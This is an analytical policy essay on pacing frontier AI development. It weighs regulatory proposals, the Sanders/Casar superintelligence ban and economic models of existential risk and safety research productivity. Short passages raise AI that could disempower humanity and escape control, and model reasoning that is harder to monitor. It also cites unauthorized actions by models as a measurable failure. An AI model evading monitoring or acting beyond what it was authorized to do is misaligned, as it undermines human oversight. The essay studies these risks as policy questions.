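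Another concern is the power the law would give officials. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the people who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes this argument and his claim that rules for the frontier would let established companies shut out new competitors. Small companies would be exempt until they got near the frontier, but a newcomer that reached it would need as many lawyers as Anthropic.

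Le Pogam is right that the regulator matters. If the law let an agency extend the 60-day waiting period as often as it liked, the wait could become a permanent ban, and a government could use that threat to punish a company it disliked. The usual remedies are a maximum length, written reasons and appeal to a court. Amodei asks for clear procedures before officials block a model. The agency would also have much less power than whoever ran the single global project that worries Carlsmith, because it would build no AI itself and many companies would continue to do so.

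### The charge that pacing is too weak

Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they fall well short of what the danger requires. He first objects to their underlying assumption that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without arguing for it. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he does not explain how the company would find that out.

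Mowshowitz also thinks a reluctant company could satisfy many of the rules on paper. It could write a risk report that met every requirement and revealed little, or run tests whose results changed nothing. Embedded evaluators might prevent this, but he reports that laboratories, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access of an employee. METR's experience at Anthropic supports his account, since Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report.

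He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it, because Amodei does not distinguish between two objections. If Amodei objects to a pause only because China would not take part, he should want to negotiate one. If he would reject even a pause that every relevant country joined, he is betting that safety research can keep up with continued progress, and he should explain why he thinks it can.

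Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop instead of slowing down. Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff. "You hit the brakes," he said, as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they presented on 23 September, would permanently forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill.

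The bill covers AI that exceeds human performance in most fields or that has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". A developer may not know whether a model fits this description until after training it. The new department would therefore have to stop development at a lower level of capability, and it would need thresholds and tests much like those that Amodei and Altman propose. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone built, which assumes that people could still control it.

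Yet OpenAI's position is closer to the bill than one would expect. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. But the limit they propose could rise and the companies would agree on it, while the bill's is permanent and the government would enforce it.

Casar responded to Amodei's November plan by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," in a message quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His bill had little chance in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won the midterm elections in November and take over in January, so some law on AI safety has become more likely. Any bill will still need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

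## What extra time would buy, 2026

A waiting period or a delayed model makes people safer only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the danger. Amodei expects a year or two to be valuable, but he has not estimated how much danger that time would remove. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when waiting is worthwhile. The most detailed of their models, from November 2026, depends on a number nobody has measured, *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger.

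### How much risk growth is worth

The simplest models leave safety research out and ask how much danger people should accept in return for getting richer. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everybody. (He made up the 1 percent for illustration.) On his assumptions, people should keep using the AI as long as

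growth rate ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life,

with the value of a year of life measured in years of average consumption. An American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so the figure today is about six. The growth is then worth 10 and the risk costs 6, so people should go ahead. But as they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

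How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists often assume that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In that case, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they should not start at all under either assumption, because from the start the expected loss from the risk is 12 and the gain from growth is only 10.

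In a second model, Jones treated the risk as a single gamble at the moment people adopt AI, and worked out the largest risk worth taking:

| Well-being from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

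In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, because consumption can only make people so much better off. Longer lives justify far more risk, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years to live, so one can be traded directly against the other. The strongest economic reason to hurry is therefore medicine, as Bostrom and Andreessen also thought, rather than growth in general.

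*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result for a danger that builds up as the economy grows. If each doubling of consumption adds less value than the one before, a planner should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if there are no medical gains, but raises it above 90 percent if there are, because all the later generations would live longer too. "Astronomical Waste" reached the opposite conclusion because Bostrom compared having advanced technology soon with having it later, while Jones compared having it now with never having it.

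He acknowledged that this leaves out much of what people disagree about. Investment in safety may lower the risk, in which case it may be best to wait until nobody can lower it further. His cutoffs apply only after that point. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of his work for effective altruists, added the option of pausing. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases.

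### When faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that growth and safety often don't conflict, contrary to what Jones assumed. Their basic model treats danger as a state risk, which builds up with time spent at each level of technology. If the world must pass through a stage with a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe a year, taking 50 years carries a total risk of about 10 percent, and taking 25 years carries about 5 percent. Stopping in the middle of the stage is worst, because the danger then never ends and a catastrophe eventually happens. Even returning to the technology of 1924 would mostly mean living through the nuclear standoffs again.

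Wealth strengthens the argument because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, much as they spend more on clean air. The danger may therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025, December version) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

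This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but it does not support racing to build more capable AI. It applies when everything that affects the danger speeds up together. The two economists give a counterexample in which protective measures improve only as years pass. The danger is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)², where *t* is the number of years from now. A technology at level 10 that arrives in year nine has a danger of 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. If it arrives in year four, the danger is 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4. Speeding up AI capability while legislators, inspectors and safety researchers work at their old pace is close to this case.

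The argument also weakens if the danger comes from moving from one technology to the next. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner changes when a disaster might happen, but not how likely it is. If haste makes the experiments riskier, for example because nobody has time to check the results, acceleration raises the total risk.

### Waiting, for people now alive

Extra time also means more deaths, a problem Bostrom (2026) returns to in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only people who exist today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replied that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

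He concluded that people now alive should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose that 1 percent of people die each year of causes that superintelligence would end, and that everyone still alive when it succeeds gains equally. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile only if safety research saves more people, on average, than that year's deaths:

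| Share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes | Stop waiting when the risk is below | Wait, starting from a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 7 years |
| 10% | 9% | 8 years |
| 5% | 17% | 4 years |
| 1% | 50% | None |

Even on this view, the right delay depends on how productive safety research is. If research achieves very little, people should go ahead at any risk up to about 50 percent, because waiting would not save them either. The wait is longest in the middle of the table, where research is moderately productive. Very productive research shortens the wait because it reduces the risk sooner.

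The timing of a pause also matters. The same number of people die during a year of waiting whenever it comes, so the best time to pause is when research reduces the danger most, which may be when researchers have a nearly finished system to study. For many of the cases he modeled, Bostrom therefore recommended moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

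Stopping that late may be difficult if AI systems are already doing most of the research, and Bostrom warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The surgery comparison is also imperfect because most people, unlike a patient who can refuse an operation, would have no say.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks the race toward superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65, so he objects as one of the people whose interests Bostrom set out to weigh in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper leaves out future generations, and Bostrom wrote in a post introducing it that anyone choosing the best date overall would have to consider other important factors too.

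### Four ways to pace a laboratory

None of these models describes how to slow a company down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international effort. A few weeks later the group suggested what the United States could do by itself, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It put the list together in about a week and called the proposals tentative:

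| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause work on frontier models | All compute serves outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, while models are weaker |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
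| A cap on risk | Each company stays below a 1% existential risk a month | Assessors must estimate the risk, under pressure from companies and perhaps from politicians |

Inspectors can seldom tell safety work from capability work, because much research is both. The rule that safety research must be public is meant to address this problem. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would have to publish the results, so it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their best models.

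The third option resembles Anthropic's 14-day wait, but with a delay about 20 times as long.

The group prefers the fourth option in principle because it limits the danger itself. A company could keep advancing as long as it could show that this was safe, and it would have a reason to choose safer designs even if they were less efficient. The example limit, a 1 percent risk per company each month, is still very high. Three AI companies that each ran that risk would together reach a 40 percent risk in about 17 months. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

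### A budget of time and safety knowledge

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) turned these options into rules in a mathematical model. Gan asks whether a government can promise both to keep the danger in any month below a ceiling and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

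The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory normally gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as the AI improves, because the AI helps with it.

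The danger per month is

(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state risk of having the current model, *k* is the step risk of each advance to a stronger one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever *S* grows by about 0.69, the danger from every later model halves. At the laboratory's normal pace, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Putting all the compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual amount but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because extra compute has diminishing returns and some of the learning needs no dedicated compute.

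Gan's central result follows from a short calculation:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month. (This is a rate, not a probability, so it can exceed 1. If it stayed constant, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.)
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, so the danger is about 57 times too high.
3. Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
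4. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the laboratory needs about 17 months of research.
5. It has 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 the deadline allows.
6. Since 17.2 ÷ 30 is about 0.57, research has to be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumed.

At half the assumed productivity, the research alone would take more than 34 months. No pause, speed limit or reordering of the work would then let the government keep both promises, so it would have to accept more danger or more delay. The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because a laboratory that spent all 30 months on safety would have no time left to build the final model.

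### Learning first, then catching up

Gan therefore looked for a plan that could work. In the best of those examined, the laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development schedule 12 months late.

A laboratory that starts its capability research a year late can follow the original schedule with a quarter of the planned share of its compute. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, doubling every six months, and originally planned to use half for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, so the 50 units it planned to start with are only 12.5 percent of the total. The share stays the same as the research continues. Six months into the research, the original plan would have used 100 of 200 units, and the delayed plan uses 100 of 800. The laboratory can put the other 87.5 percent of its compute into safety throughout.

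The laboratory has to achieve 6.8 halvings, because advancing at full pace adds as much danger at the end as the final model does. At the assumed productivity, the first year provides about 4.1 halvings and the next 18 months about 5.8, for a total of 9.9. Dividing 6.8 by 9.9 gives 0.69, the lowest productivity at which the plan meets both promises. Gan does not know whether any plan can meet them at a productivity between 0.57 and 0.69.

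At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent. It is 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. But customers receive nothing for 30 months. Cheaper versions leave them some compute after the first phase:

| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Value of services lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
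| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling at the assumed productivity | None | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Seven and a half months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

Evidence about productivity is therefore very valuable. If a government could rule out productivity below the assumed value, it could choose the last plan and lose less than a third of the services it would lose under the second plan.

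The 13 percent is misleadingly small, because the five years include a long period after development ends, when the laboratory has far more compute. Over the first two years, customers lose everything, and no company could easily survive that. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling under any rule, but the plan cuts off the customer revenue that would pay for much of that growth. If compute stopped growing, the laboratory would again need half of it for capability research after the pause. A government could pay for the chips instead, but the plan would then be a large public project as well as a regulation.

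A pause need not cut off customers in this way. The AI Futures Project's first option gives them all the compute during the pause. In the interview that Reed summarized, Geoffrey Irving argued that society could spend years learning to use existing models better even if companies stopped training new ones, so he was relatively unconcerned that a pause would halt economic growth. In Gan's model, however, safety learning proceeds at only half its usual speed when customers get all the compute, which leaves less safety at the end of the pause. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), examines whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay development.

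### Early or late

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both want much of the extra time to come late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, however, a 12-month pause that moves the capability researchers' compute to safety does the most good at the beginning, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The first model is almost harmless, so waiting with it adds little risk, and what researchers learn makes all the later models safer. A pause that starts after about month 17 of the 18 does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous by then and few later models remain to benefit from the research.

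Gan then tested the argument for delaying the pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, pausing at the start is still best. If half of what researchers learn early also loses its value as models change, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. Starting at that point leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately and 75 percent for not pausing. In these examples, the start date matters far less than whether the pause happens and how researchers use it.

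The choice of rule matters more when research is disappointing. Suppose that safety research achieves nothing at all. Minimum compute shares that delay development by a year then *raise* the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models and learn nothing that makes them safer. Making researchers use older models raises it by about 17 points, since that rule adds most of its delay near the end. (Gan used a lag of 21 months here, which is the lag that produces a year's delay, instead of the nine months in the original proposal.)

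Even if the research is useless, a year's pause at the start still lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. This is the overhang that Belrose and others feared, but here it helps. The result assumes that moving twice as fast doubles the step risk per month, so the total risk for each step stays the same. If sudden jumps are disproportionately dangerous, as critics of a pause believe, the pause helps less and could do harm.

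Unlike these rules, a cap on risk keeps the danger fixed and lets the timetable change. In Gan's scenario, the cap delays development by 12 months at the assumed research productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. Minimum compute shares keep the timetable fixed, so weak research leads to more danger instead of more delay. A government worried mainly about a rival will prefer minimum shares, and one worried mainly about losing control will prefer the cap.

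### The numbers behind the model

All these figures depend on judgments. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would develop and how hard alignment would be.

The assumed productivity also comes from that example. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this regulation as equivalent to a 12-month pause and calculated that safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of later danger each month to produce the same improvement. The minimum of 0.57 is therefore 57 percent of a rate derived from a guess. The model can show what follows if safety research works this well, but it is not evidence that the research does.

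Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged in Gan's model, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling by the same proportion. If the full-speed risk is 10 percent and the ceiling stays the same, the final AI model is only about 4.4 times too dangerous. Correcting that takes 2.1 halvings, or roughly six months of research, and the minimum productivity falls to about 0.21. Optimists about AI can therefore use the same equations to argue that a short delay is enough.

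If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the minimum falls slightly, to 0.50, and the plan to learn first works at 0.59 or above. But customers go without service for four years, and the five-year loss rises from 13 to 43 percent.

The monthly ceiling offers less protection than it seems to. A laboratory that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77 percent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plans in the table are much safer because their monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be safer, but assessors would have to forecast further ahead to apply it.

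(Gan had Anthropic's Claude derive and check the algebra, under the author's direction, and then checked the output. A model that helps economists study pacing may help safety researchers too, but the arithmetic in this case was easy to verify, and most safety research is not.)

### Evidence on safety productivity

There is no direct measurement of safety productivity, so experiments with automated researchers are the closest substitute. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents covered a single alignment problem. A broader study of automated alignment researchers, in August 2026, covered ten target failures, with 28 human researchers. Such studies can show whether AI speeds up a given kind of safety work. They are much weaker evidence about the total danger, because people had to identify the failures before anyone could work on them. Even fixing all ten would reduce the risk by an unknown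 amount, since nobody knows what share of it they represent.

Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. For instance, if a benchmark counts false answers, a model that knows more will give fewer of them even if nobody has worked on its honesty. Rising scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that safety research is productive. They also don't show whether a model would behave well when it had a reason not to. To isolate the effect of safety research, researchers would have to compare equally capable models that had received different amounts of it.

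Some safety knowledge may also lose its value. OpenAI, for example, has reported that its newest model's written reasoning is harder to monitor. If researchers spend a year perfecting a method that fails on the next generation of models, they gain much less than Gan's main scenario assumes. In a version of Gan's model where half of all safety knowledge loses its value as AI advances, the plan of learning first requires research to be more productive than assumed, instead of 69 percent as productive.

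Irving thinks that alignment researchers inside AI companies now face diminishing returns and should move to governments or independent non-profits. He also wants more theory, because he thinks experiments on frontier models can only study systems less capable than a superintelligence. In 2023, Belrose held almost the opposite view, that theory without strong models had been largely useless. If Irving is right, a pause would hold back safety research less than its critics fear, because much of the valuable work does not need the next model. But theory may take much longer than a year to produce anything a company can use.

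Laboratories could measure how well a safety method carries over to newer models by applying it unchanged to each one. Suppose a method reduces unauthorized actions from 40 to 10 per million on one model, which is two halvings, but only from 60 to 30 per million on the next, which is one. Measured in halvings, half of the protection has carried over. Repeating this test for many methods and several generations of models would give a regulator a rough estimate of how quickly safety knowledge becomes outdated, at least for failures that people can already count.
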